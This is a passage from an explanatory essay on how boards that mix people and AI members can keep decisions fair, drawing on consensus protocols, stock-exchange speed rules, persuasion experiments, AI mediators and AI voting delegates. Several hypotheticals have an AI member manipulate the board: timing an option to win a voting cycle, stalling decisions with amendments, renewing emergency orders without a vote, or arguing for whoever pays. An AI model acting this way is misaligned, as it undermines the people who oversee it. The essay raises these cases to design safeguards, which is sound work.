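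Engineers can get around this with procedures that toss coins, which can reach agreement with probability 1. In 1988, Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer also described procedures that never produce contradictory decisions, however slow the network gets, and that finish once messages start arriving within some time limit. In practice, engineers set a timeout and treat any machine that misses it as crashed.

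A group that uses a timeout can't tell whether a silent member is slow or absent, so it treats both the same way. Being counted as absent does little harm to a machine, which can rejoin the network and copy the decisions it missed, but a person who misses a vote loses their say in it. If the board based its timeout on how fast its AI members usually reply, it might choose ten minutes and treat all nine people as absent from every decision.

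A quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part, does not necessarily ensure that people take part. If ten copies of the AI system vote alongside the board's nine people, the copies are a majority and could hold a valid meeting by themselves in the middle of the night. The board could instead require answers from at least five of the nine people. A clerk can also telephone anyone who has not answered, which usually settles whether the person is ill or only busy, but no clerk could do this for 1,440 proposals a day.

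### How the first to answer influences a group

Even when everyone answers in time, the first answer can influence the rest. Kuroda and colleagues tested this with a final sample of 84 people, who saw 40 red and blue dots for a third of a second and had to say which colour was more common. Participants first did the task alone, taking 2.27 seconds on average and answering 67.4% of trials correctly. The slower ones were generally more accurate. The researchers then paired them at random and showed each person the partner's answer as soon as the partner gave it.

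A pair's average accuracy depended on how cautious its hastier member was, and the other member's caution had no detectable effect. Yet people were about as accurate in pairs as they had been alone. Hasty members became more careful when they had a partner, and careful members gave less weight to their partners' choices.

The experiment involved small differences in speed between people, who earned money only for their own answers. If an AI system is both faster and more accurate than its colleagues, faster answers are no longer more likely to be wrong, so following it would often be sensible. An AI system may also lack the adjustment that protected the pairs. A person who realises that a partner is more careful can slow down, but an AI system will do so only if its training or instructions lead it to.

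If everyone follows the first answer, the board also loses the independent opinions that make voting useful. Reina, Njougouo and colleagues (2023), in *Studying speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision-making*, simulated 500 agents choosing between two options, one slightly worse than the other. Agents promoted the better option more often. When each agent surveyed all the others and adopted the most popular option, the group agreed quickly but could settle on the worse one, especially if it started with more supporters. When each agent copied one other agent at random, the group took longer to agree but chose the better option much more reliably. AI members that can read every opinion at once resemble the agents who surveyed everybody, so the board has reason to keep them from reaching a consensus until the people have answered.

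Song and Taylor (2022), in *Coupling Asymmetry Optimizes Collective Dynamics over Multiplex Networks*, modelled 21 corporate executives, each with a personal AI agent. The executives were connected by real data on who mentored whom, and the agents also communicated with one another. Each participant's position on a proposal was a number, positive for support and negative for opposition, that moved towards the numbers of their contacts until everyone agreed. Song and Taylor varied how fast the executives and the agents worked, and how strongly each group influenced the other, to find the combination that produced agreement soonest.

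Mutual influence worked best when the two groups moved at similar enough speeds. When one was much faster, the quickest way to agree was for one group to direct the other and ignore its opinions. The best combination had AI agents that coordinated somewhat faster than the executives and had more influence over them. If the two groups are strongly connected, this combination gives the executives' initial opinions only about a quarter of the weight in the final decision. Those opinions have no weight if the agents direct the executives outright.

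Song and Taylor warn against applying these results to real organisations, because the results depend on the particular networks studied. They also measured only how soon the participants agreed, and a board can agree quickly by ignoring most of its members. Judging mixed groups by how fast they decide therefore tends to favour designs that leave people out.

### What stock exchanges did about speed

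Financial markets have the longest experience with participants of very different speeds. Most exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so a trader who is a millionth of a second ahead can take the whole profit. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim described the consequences in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). One company spent about $300 million on a cable that cut a message's round trip between New York and Chicago from 16 thousandths of a second to 13.

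"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" examines two investments that follow the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price of one moved, traders could profit by buying or selling the other before its price caught up. Between 2005 and 2011, competition among traders shortened the typical opportunity from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from being first to each one hardly changed.

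Traders can profit from an outdated offer even if everyone is equally fast. Suppose a dealer offers shares at $10 and news arrives that they are worth $11. The dealer tries to cancel the offer while twenty other traders try to accept it. The exchange processes one message at a time, and the first will probably come from one of the other traders. Dealers recover these losses by offering everyone worse prices.

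Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect sealed orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. A dealer whose offer had become outdated would have until the end of the interval to cancel it, and traders who wanted the same outdated offer would have to compete on price. Being slightly faster would help only when news broke just before the interval closed. If the speed advantage is *a* and the interval is *T*, that happens in a fraction *a*/*T* of cases, or one in a thousand for an advantage of one ten-thousandth of a second and an interval of a tenth of a second.

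In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill examined messages from the London Stock Exchange. They found that these races occurred about once a minute for each large company's shares and accounted for roughly a fifth of trading volume. They estimated that eliminating the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, but this figure does not come from observing a market that adopted batch auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange made the opposite change in 2020, replacing auctions every few seconds with continuous trading.

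Some exchanges have tried deliberately delaying orders with "speed bumps". The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a long coil of cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. IEX can update the prices of certain waiting orders without this delay, so fast traders have less chance to exploit outdated prices. Edwin Hu, an economist at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, found that trading costs fell and prices became more efficient after IEX became a full exchange in 2016.

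The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a different kind of speed bump in 2015. It delayed orders that accepted existing offers by a few thousandths of a second, but let dealers post certain new offers without delay. In *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found that this helped fast dealers on Alpha avoid losses but raised costs in the wider market. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), a Bank of Canada study by Lisa Anderson and colleagues, found no evidence of harm to the wider market. The disagreement is a good reason for caution about rules that slow some participants and exempt others.

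A uniform delay would help the water board less than a shared round. If the board delayed every message in the contract negotiation by a day, the contractor would need about one day to make a counter-offer and the board's negotiator about two. Under the assumption that gave the contractor 99.9%, its share would fall to two thirds. A shared round, which collects both sides' answers at the same time, would reduce it to half.

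### Rounds, notice and sealed votes

A board that meets once a week already works in batches, but its members differ in speed far more than stock traders do. If the board accepts evidence until it votes, people who need a day to respond can't answer anything that arrives on the last day. That day is one seventh of the week, while the equivalent period in the stock market example is one thousandth of the interval. The board would have to meet once every thousand days to match that ratio.

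A minimum notice period is more practical. The board could accept proposals and evidence until Thursday and vote the following Tuesday, which gives everyone several days to read the same final list. Similarly, American federal agencies must generally publish a new regulation at least 30 days before it takes effect, so the people it binds have time to prepare.

Without a cut-off, the fastest participant can always act last. The preferences of the three groups on the board form a cycle, in which release beats restrictions, restrictions beat waiting and waiting beats release. If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third will win. An AI system with no vote could therefore make any of the three win by holding it back until the final minute. The board can prevent this by fixing the list of options in advance and drawing the voting order by lot.

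A group can also extend the deadline whenever a new proposal arrives. In a 2002 study, Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels compared eBay auctions, which ended at a fixed time, with Amazon auctions, which continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. They found much more last-minute bidding on eBay. Automatic extensions suit auctions because each bid commits the bidder to pay if it wins. On the water board, an AI system could postpone an unwelcome decision indefinitely by filing a new amendment every few days, so the board would need to limit the number of extensions.

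The board also needs to limit the number of proposals. If each person can answer one a day, the board can consider seven a week. An AI system that writes a proposal in a minute could fill all seven places before anyone else had opened the agenda. The board could let each of its ten members submit one proposal and choose seven by lot, giving the rest priority the following week. It would still have to decide how long each proposal may be.

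Sealed votes stop the first answer from influencing the others. The clerk should open all the ballots together and keep their arrival times secret, since hesitation can reveal how close a member was to voting the other way. The AI system can still share its forecasts before the deadline for evidence, so the board gets the information but does not learn how the system voted until everyone has voted.

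These rules give each member the same number of turns, but some can still do more thinking than others. Between Thursday and Tuesday, the AI system can test thousands of possible decisions while each person reads seven proposals. The board could ask the system to spend some of that time answering members' questions.

### How long a round should last

A round should be long enough for people to answer, but each extra day adds less than the one before. Suppose the nine people vote without the AI system. Their response times are exponentially distributed with a mean of one day, so each person's chance of answering within *T* days is 1 − e^(−*T*). Each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and the board tosses a coin if there is a tie or nobody answers.

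| Deadline | Each person answers in time | All nine answer in time | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4% | almost never | 53.2% |
| 1 day | 63% | 2% | 68.3% |
| 3 days | 95% | 63% | 72.5% |
| 7 days | 99.9% | 99% | 73.3% |

A deadline equal to the average response time, here one day, is a poor choice if the board wants everyone's vote, because all nine people answer in time in only 2% of cases. If the board needs only most of the votes, a three-day deadline is nearly as good as a seven-day one.

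The right deadline also depends on how much harm delay does. Extending the deadline from one day to three raises accuracy by about four percentage points, which is worthwhile if each extra day loses less than about 2% of the difference in value between the better option and the worse one. Extending it from three days to seven is worthwhile only if each extra day loses less than about 0.2%. A decision about which water mains to replace next year easily justifies a seven-day deadline, but a decision about a leaking main may not justify even three days.

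The table probably makes short deadlines look better than they are. It was calculated as if people who answer late are no more accurate than the others, but the slower people in the dot experiment were more often right. Members may also be slow because they are checking something. The board should measure how long its members take on different kinds of question and set a separate deadline for each kind. It should exclude the AI system from any average, since adding copies of it would lower the average without helping people read faster.

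### Emergencies and decisions that lapse

Stopping the fast participants is sometimes the safest response to an emergency. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes as automated traders sold to one another. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically halted trading in the main share-index future for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. The pause gave buyers time to return, though it was too short for most people to work out what had happened.

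If each hour of delay in a flood loses 5% of what the right decision would save, nothing is left to save after twenty hours, so a vote with a one-day deadline is useless. A one-hour vote is right only slightly more often than a coin toss, while the AI system answers in a minute and is right 90% of the time. The board therefore has good reason to let the system act first. But the system could be accurate on average and still do poorly in a dangerous flood, as it could in an unfamiliar drought. The board should test it on past and simulated emergencies before giving it this power.

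The board could make such orders provisional, so that they lapse after, say, three days unless at least five people confirm them. That way, slow members don't lose control by failing to answer in time. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 similarly lets ministers make emergency regulations before Parliament votes on them, but the regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them.

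A time limit fails if renewal is too easy. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades. An AI system could renew an order within a minute of its lapsing, so the board should forbid it to repeat an order, or issue one with much the same effect, without a vote. The system also should not decide what counts as an emergency. That could depend instead on readings from a river gauge that the system cannot alter, or on the judgment of a member on call.

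A later vote can't undo every action. If a water board's AI system closes a valve, the board can reopen it at its next meeting, but if the system empties a reservoir, the board can't get the water back. The board could let the system close valves on its own authority, limit how much water it may release before a person answers, and keep a member on call who can reply within ten minutes when the system needs to release more.

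## Hearing arguments when some participants write more than others can read

A few days' notice helps the people on the water board only if that is enough time to read everything. An AI member can file a thousand pages before the deadline without breaking any rule, but its human colleagues still can't read them all in time to answer.

### Speaking, being heard and answering

In 1989 the philosopher Joshua Cohen described ideal deliberation as a process in which participants are equal because each can put items on the agenda, propose solutions, and offer reasons for or against any proposal. Offering reasons achieves little if nobody takes them in, so equality in deliberation also requires an equal chance to be heard and to answer others.

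If a board votes without hearing arguments, it doesn't learn the reasons behind the votes. *Full-Stack Alignment* gives the example of two communities that disagree about free speech and content moderation. A ranking records only that they prefer different things. In a conversation, one side can explain that free speech helps people find the truth, the other can explain that harmful speech threatens people's dignity and safety, and both may refine their positions.

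Listening to someone speak takes as long as speaking, so nobody can say more than the others have time to hear. In written discussion, people can read faster than others write. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues timed champion debaters arguing online, who averaged 54 words in 95 seconds, or about 34 words a minute. At Brysbaert's figure of 238 words a minute for reading, each reader needs less than nine minutes to read an hour of such writing, but more than eight hours to read an hour of output from a model that writes 2,000 words a minute.

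### A reading budget for the water board

Suppose each of the nine people on the board spends two hours a week writing and five hours reading. Each writes about 4,100 words and can read about 71,400. The other eight people's papers come to 32,800 words. That leaves each person time to read 38,600 words from the AI system, which it can write in 19 minutes.

If it writes for two hours, as the people do, it produces 240,000 words. The table assumes that people who can't read everything choose pages at random.

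| Who writes for two hours | Words for each person to read | Share that fits in five hours | Words read from each colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine people | 32,800 | all | 4,100 |
| Nine people and one AI copy | 272,800 | 26% | 1,070 |
| Nine people and ten AI copies | 2.4 million | 3% | 120 |

With ten copies, everyone has the same two hours to contribute, but colleagues spend only about half a minute reading what each person wrote. The people could protect themselves by reading each other first and the AI system last, but they would then miss most of what the best forecaster on the board wrote.

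Answering arguments takes even longer than reading them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI systems made about one checkable factual claim for every 50 words. At that rate, even the 38,600 words that the people have time to read would contain about 750 claims. If checking a claim takes five minutes, nine people dividing the work would each need almost seven hours to check them all.

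### Floods of submissions to public bodies

Public consultations already face this problem, although the best-known floods of comments did not depend on AI-written arguments. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments in 2017, it received 22 million, and more than 80% were deemed fake, according to Asia News Network's *AI-generated text undermining societal norms in Japan* (2023).

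The British government received 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and youth vaping, and its health department identified 90,835 of them (76%) as coming from bots. University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that almost all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while four in five of the valid respondents supported them. Removing the bot responses reversed the apparent balance of opinion. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) adds that the flagged responses contained only multiple-choice answers, and that the researchers could not check the department's classification. These responses distorted a count of opinions but gave nobody anything to read, so the remedies for copies and false names apply to them.

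In June 2025, Southern California's air quality board voted 7–5 against rules that would have raised the cost of gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emailed comments opposing them, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by GovTech, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform. Language patterns and metadata made agency staff suspicious, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written.

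Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the emails. Five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign. The emails also may not have decided the vote, because almost 40 local governments opposed the rules and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue.

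Reading the emails would have been a large job in any case. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that form comments in US consultations on AI average 184 words. At that length, one person would need about 257 hours to read 20,000 comments. The study excluded every comment shorter than two pages because earlier research had found that short comments rarely contain much substance. Length was a reasonable sign of effort when people had to write the comments themselves, but an AI system can expand a form letter to two pages in seconds.

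Real people can also flood a consultation with text. In February 2025, Japan's economy ministry found that 46 people had sent 3,940 comments on its energy plan, about a tenth of the total. It suspected they had used AI, according to a Sankei News report summarised in *Massive public comment submission with generated AI* (2025).

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for such surges in 12 countries. They considered 2,288 services and kept 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources had attributed a surge to AI. Requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. Cases selected this way can't show how much of the increase AI caused, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT's release. But the growth in length and complexity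 suggests that limiting the number of submissions would miss much of the problem.

California has responded with SB 1159, whose February version defined "person" and "member of the public" to exclude AI systems in the state's laws on open meetings and public records, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1159* (2026). The governor approved the bill on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Another new law, listed by the California State Assembly (2026), forbids employers of lobbyists to send officials messages in people's names without those people's permission. These laws help against senders who don't exist or never agreed, but they help less when 46 real people have a great deal to submit or when a board has invited its AI system to speak.

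### How well AI systems persuade

A member that writes too much wastes its colleagues' time, and if it also argues better than they do, it can change the decision. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, the conversations shifted agreement by 9.4 percentage points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

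The same instruction made some models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccuracy was probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

The 2026 study compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. It included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI system or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised about 15 pence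 more per person.

Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to replies of about 50 words that took about 92 seconds to arrive. Its advantage over debaters who had practised against it fell from 4.1 points to zero, which is strong evidence that much of the advantage came from volume. The number of checkable claims in a conversation also predicted persuasion closely, but it can't fully explain it, because the limited AI still made about 12 claims per conversation and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, who made fewer than five.

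Listeners were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were false. A board therefore can't assume that its members will discount false arguments.

Suppose an AI advocate raises each board member's chance of choosing its side by 13 percentage points, about the size of its effect in the debating experiment. A member who would otherwise be right 60% of the time is then right 73% of the time when the advocate has the better case and 47% of the time when it has the worse one. These figures are only illustrative, because the experiment measured shifts on an opinion scale rather than votes.

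| Who argues before the nine people vote | The board is right |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 73% |
| An AI that backs the side it believes is right, and is correct 90% of the time | 88% |
| An AI that backs its owner's side, which is right half the time | 68% |
| Two equally persuasive AIs on opposite sides | 73% |

Persuasive skill helps the board when the advocate is honest and well informed, and harms it when the advocate argues for whoever pays. The board can't tell these cases apart by how convincing the argument is.

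The effects may be smaller on a real board, because in the experiments one persuader talked to one stranger and nobody else was there to reply. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again a median of ten months later. That is somewhat reassuring for public opinion, but the water board votes on Tuesday, which is too soon for fading to help much.

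Warnings of bias may help a little. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot was biased against their party weakened its influence on four topics and had almost no effect on two others. But such warnings also weaken the influence of an accurate adviser, and anyone who dislikes the adviser's forecasts could issue them.

### The Habermas Machine

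An AI system can also help a group by writing on everyone's behalf. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the best-known example, the Habermas Machine, and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people can reach agreement by reasoning together under fair conditions. The machine works with small groups, usually of about five people, as follows.

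1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts several possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system treats the predicted rankings as ballots and picks a winner by the Schulze method. This compares drafts in pairs and, if the results form a cycle, gives priority to the strongest chains of victories.
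5. The people read the winning statement and write criticisms of it.
6. The language model uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the system ranks them in the same way.
7. The people choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Because of the predictions, people have to read only a few of the drafts. The procedure gives everyone the same number of turns, and nobody has to read the others' opinions. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The human mediators were other participants, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with an experienced professional. Groups were less divided after the process, and the revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms without abandoning the majority's position.

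However, the participants never talked to each other, and the machine did not check whether their opinions were true. If all nine people on the water board believed a faulty flood report, the machine would help them agree without correcting the error. It is better suited to disputes over values, such as how to share water in a drought, than to forecasts.

### Several statements instead of one

A single statement can hide disagreement. *Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Sara Fish, Paul Gölz and colleagues, instead proposes having a language model produce a short list of statements that represents the group in proportion to its members' views. With nine people and three statements, any three people who agree strongly enough should have a statement of their own.

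Suppose the procedure chooses *k* statements for *n* people. It assigns each person to one statement, with *n*/*k* people per statement. It guarantees that, for any rating level, no group of *n*/*k* people all rate some other statement at or above that level while each rates their own assigned statement below it. This condition is called balanced justified representation.

For the water board, the language model searches for the statement whose third-highest rating is greatest. The three people who like it most are assigned to it and leave the pool. The model then repeats the search for the remaining six people, and the last three get the third statement.

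To prove this, suppose three farmers would all rate some statement 8 out of 10, but each rated the statement they were assigned below 8. When the model chose the statement for the first of them to leave the pool, all three were still in it, so the model could have chosen the statement they all liked, which had a third-highest rating of at least 8. It chose the statement with the greatest third-highest rating, so everyone who left with that statement rated it at least 8. That includes the first of the three farmers to leave, which contradicts the assumption.

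The guarantee depends on the model finding the best statement and predicting ratings correctly. Niclas Boehmer, Fish and Ariel Procaccia (2025) extended the method to models that do this only approximately, and let organisers limit the list's total length. In a trial of the original method on the question of how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 Americans felt that a list of five statements mostly or perfectly captured their views. The guarantee also depends on who counts as a participant. Ten AI copies counted alongside nine people would be entitled to about half the list.

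A larger trial in 2025 let residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, submit ideas for their city and vote on each other's. About 8,000 people cast more than a million votes on some 4,000 ideas, and an AI tool summarised the results. Participants averaged about 130 votes each, so the typical participant read only a small fraction of the ideas. The method spread the reading among thousands of people, which a board of nine cannot do.

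### The power to choose the wording

The obvious objection to AI mediators is that whoever drafts the statement influences the result, even if the group can vote it down. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 how large this influence can be. Suppose the water board must decide how much to cut water use in a drought. Each member prefers cuts closer to their ideal, the median member's ideal is 10%, and there will be no cut if the board rejects the proposal. A mediator biased toward deep cuts can propose 19%. The median member prefers this to no cut, because 19% is nine points from the ideal and no cut is ten points away. Everyone who wants larger cuts also prefers it, so the proposal passes with at least five votes. A mediator biased toward small cuts could get 1% passed just as easily.

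The Habermas Machine's criticism round reduces this power, since members can complain that 19% is too much. But the same system interprets the complaints, and the final vote is between two of its own drafts. Requiring the AI to behave neutrally doesn't solve the problem either. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) instructs an AI guide not to argue for or against a policy, praise a participant's position or try to make it less extreme. Such rules are useful when the AI talks to one person before a meeting, but a mediator that drafts a common statement still has to choose a number such as the 19%.

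Letting members propose amendments works better. If anyone can put 10% against the mediator's 19%, 10% wins, and no other figure can beat it. The mediator is still useful for finding proposals that people had not thought of. This protection is weaker when a decision has several parts, because the options may then form a cycle in which each loses to another. The board can also compare drafts from different developers' models, and check the predicted rankings against members' real ones. Human chairs and clerks have always had some power over wording, but a board usually knows whom its clerk favours, and one clerk doesn't draft for thousands of boards at once.

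### Making room for everyone's arguments

The simplest way to keep submissions within the time members have to read is to limit their length. If each of the ten members may submit 4,100 words a week, everyone can read the other nine submissions in about two and a half hours. The experiment with short, slow replies suggests that the limit also removes much of the AI's advantage in persuasion. The limit doesn't deter poorer participants, as Schmitz and colleagues point out a fee would. But submissions of the same length can still contain different numbers of claims, and the limit cuts useful analysis along with padding. The board could let the AI system put longer material in an annex that members consult when they have questions.

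Summaries save more time. If an AI system reduces each member's argument to 200 words, the whole set takes about eight minutes to read. Each author can check their own summary in less than a minute and reject it if it is unfair. This catches misrepresentation but not bias in the order or emphasis of the set, which no single author can judge. In a large consultation, organisers can ask a random sample of authors to check their summaries. If 5% of summaries are wrong, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one of them. But at the response rate in Southern California, the organisers would have to contact more than 3,400 people to get 100 replies.

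A board that worries about one-sided arguments can appoint two AI advisers to oppose each other. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models argue for different answers to questions about a text that the judges could not see. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. The debaters could use quotations that the system checked against the text, which gave the truthful side an advantage. If the water board's two advisers are equally persuasive, debate helps only when the truth is easier to defend. That may not be the case when farmers and the city compete for the same water, or when both advisers run on the same model and miss the same flaw.

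The public body that has to hear the most people usually has the least time to read. It can choose a panel by lot, a method called sortition, and give the panel enough time to study the question. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes sortition as the usual way to select people for deliberative processes. In 40 hours, a panel member can read about 570,000 words, eight times what the water board can read in a week. The panel still needs balanced briefings, because a persuasive adviser could influence everyone on it.

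The organisers must draw lots among people instead of submissions. If Southern California's air board had picked 100 comments at random from its inbox, nearly all would have come from the CiviClick campaign, whereas the 20,000 emails would have had no effect on a random draw of 100 residents.

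## Letting AI delegates vote for people

A panel chosen by lot lets a few people read proposals for everyone else. Another approach gives each citizen an AI delegate that reads every proposal and votes as its owner would. Delegates can answer within minutes, so their owners would not miss deadlines. Each person would still have one vote, so nobody would gain votes by running extra copies.

### One agent for each citizen

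*One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) argues that direct democracy is impossible in large societies because nobody has time to form an opinion on every law. Lavi proposes giving each citizen an AI agent that would vote on every bill, trained to reflect the citizen's political views, ethical intuitions and spending priorities. Citizens could decide how much freedom to give their agents, and could step in and vote themselves. Lavi compares the agent to a lawyer, who works for a client but knows more about the subject, rather than to a copy of the client.

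Lavi expects some problems to remain even if the agents work perfectly. Public opinion could swing towards extreme views, so some laws would still have to be harder to change than others. The leaders who could set up the system would lose power by doing so. The agents would also know their owners' politics. Lavi replies partly that people care less about political privacy than they used to, but a secret ballot also keeps people from selling their votes or being bullied over them. An employer who could inspect an employee's agent would learn how that employee would vote on everything.

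The security technologist Bruce Schneier asks in *Reimagining Democracy* (2025) how people would feel about a device in their pocket that voted for them thousands of times a day, using preferences inferred from their actions. *Full-Stack Alignment* objects that generative social choice, which guesses what a population would approve from its past preferences, lacks accountability and treats those preferences as static. The criticism applies to personal delegates too. Suppose a farmer tells his delegate during a wet spring that he opposes limits on water use. By August his well is dry and he would vote for limits, but the delegate may keep voting against them.

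*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes representatives guided by structured models of people's values, such as the moral graph. To build one, a language model interviews people about a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing. Some people who first wanted ChatGPT to cite the Bible said, on reflection, that the girl should have opportunities to consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one value to another becomes wiser, and these judgments link the values in the graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered both the process and its result fair.

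A representative could use the graph to respond quickly to a new situation and justify its response, so people could at least inspect its reasons. Values also probably change more slowly than opinions about particular proposals. But the farmer may value fairness to his neighbours in both spring and August, and that alone does not settle how he would vote. Because the graph describes a whole population, one dissatisfied person cannot withdraw their mandate as they could from a personal delegate.

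### How well models predict votes

Lavi leaves errors and bias to other researchers, but if a delegate often votes differently from its owner, the owner does not really have a vote. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested predictions on 267 Brazilians who made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. The policies came from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. Six language models trained on half the participants, then predicted the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political orientation. The best model was right 77% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

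Gudiño-Rosero also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. This is a useful baseline because voters in a representative democracy have to accept a candidate's whole programme. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants chose one of Lula's policies, the rule predicted it 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. The models could also predict choices between two policies from the same candidate, which the rule cannot do.

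These models are small and old by 2026 standards, and they were predicting the choices of strangers. A delegate that had talked with its owner for months would probably do better. However, all six were more accurate for liberals than conservatives, and for people with a college education than those without one.

Someone's party can also be a good guide to how they will vote. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had models predict the votes of members of the European Parliament. A simple rule, that members vote as their political group usually does, was right 65% of the time. The models did worse than a second rule, which copied the group's majority on the particular vote. A forecaster would not know that majority in advance, but a citizen who trusts a party could often wait for the party to announce its position.

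### Random errors and one-sided errors

In a large electorate, delegates can make many mistakes without changing the result, provided that the mistakes are equally common on both sides. Suppose a share *s* of people support a proposal. If delegates vote wrongly for a fraction *e*₁ of supporters and *e*₂ of opponents, the share of votes in favour is

*s*(1 − *e*₁) + (1 − *s*)*e*₂.

| Delegates' errors when 52% of people are in favour | Votes in favour |
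|---|---|
| None | 52.0% |
| 10% on both sides | 51.6% |
| 10% of supporters and 5% of opponents | 49.2% |
| 10% of supporters only | 46.8% |

If delegates make errors equally often for both sides, this shrinks the majority's lead without reversing it, unless they are wrong at least half the time. But an error rate of 4% is enough to defeat the proposal if delegates miscast only supporters' votes.

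A small group cannot rely on random errors to cancel out. If the water board's members are split five to four and each of their nine delegates has an independent 10% chance of voting wrongly, the minority wins about 29% of the time.

Errors also affect how much each person's vote counts. When an owner changes their mind, the delegate's expected vote changes by only 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the delegate's error rate. Someone whose delegate is wrong 30% of the time therefore has half the influence of someone whose delegate is wrong 10% of the time. If delegates understand educated people better, or if richer people can buy better ones, those groups will have more influence even though everyone has one vote.

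The available evidence suggests that many errors are one-sided. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model predict how thousands of survey respondents had voted in three American presidential elections. They gave the models each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of individual votes correctly, and their predicted overall vote shares were off by 3.1 points for Claude and 1.4 for Llama.

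The overall errors were small, but the errors within some groups were larger. Claude's estimate of the Democratic share in 2020 was 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women. In all three elections, it exaggerated the difference between men and women to about three times its real size. Both models overestimated the Democratic share among Native Americans by about 14 points, although this figure comes from only 89 people.

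Asking Claude repeatedly did not help, because it gave the same answer in all five attempts for more than 99% of voters. Telling it to avoid under-representing voters' racial or ethnic communities raised its largest error for any racial group for 2020 from 12.4 points to 25.8. Withholding voters' education reduced its largest error for any education group by 64% without making it less accurate overall, but withholding race made its errors for racial groups worse. Designers therefore cannot assume that more personal information or an instruction to be fair will make a delegate more representative.

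Qi and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Majumdar and co-authors that AI choices agreed with human choices more consistently for whole groups than for individuals. The two findings are compatible, since adding up votes cancels out random errors but preserves errors in the same direction. The results also concern profiles of people the models had never interacted with. Personal delegates might make fewer such errors, but finding out would require testing them group by group.

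### Voting for what people want or what is good for them

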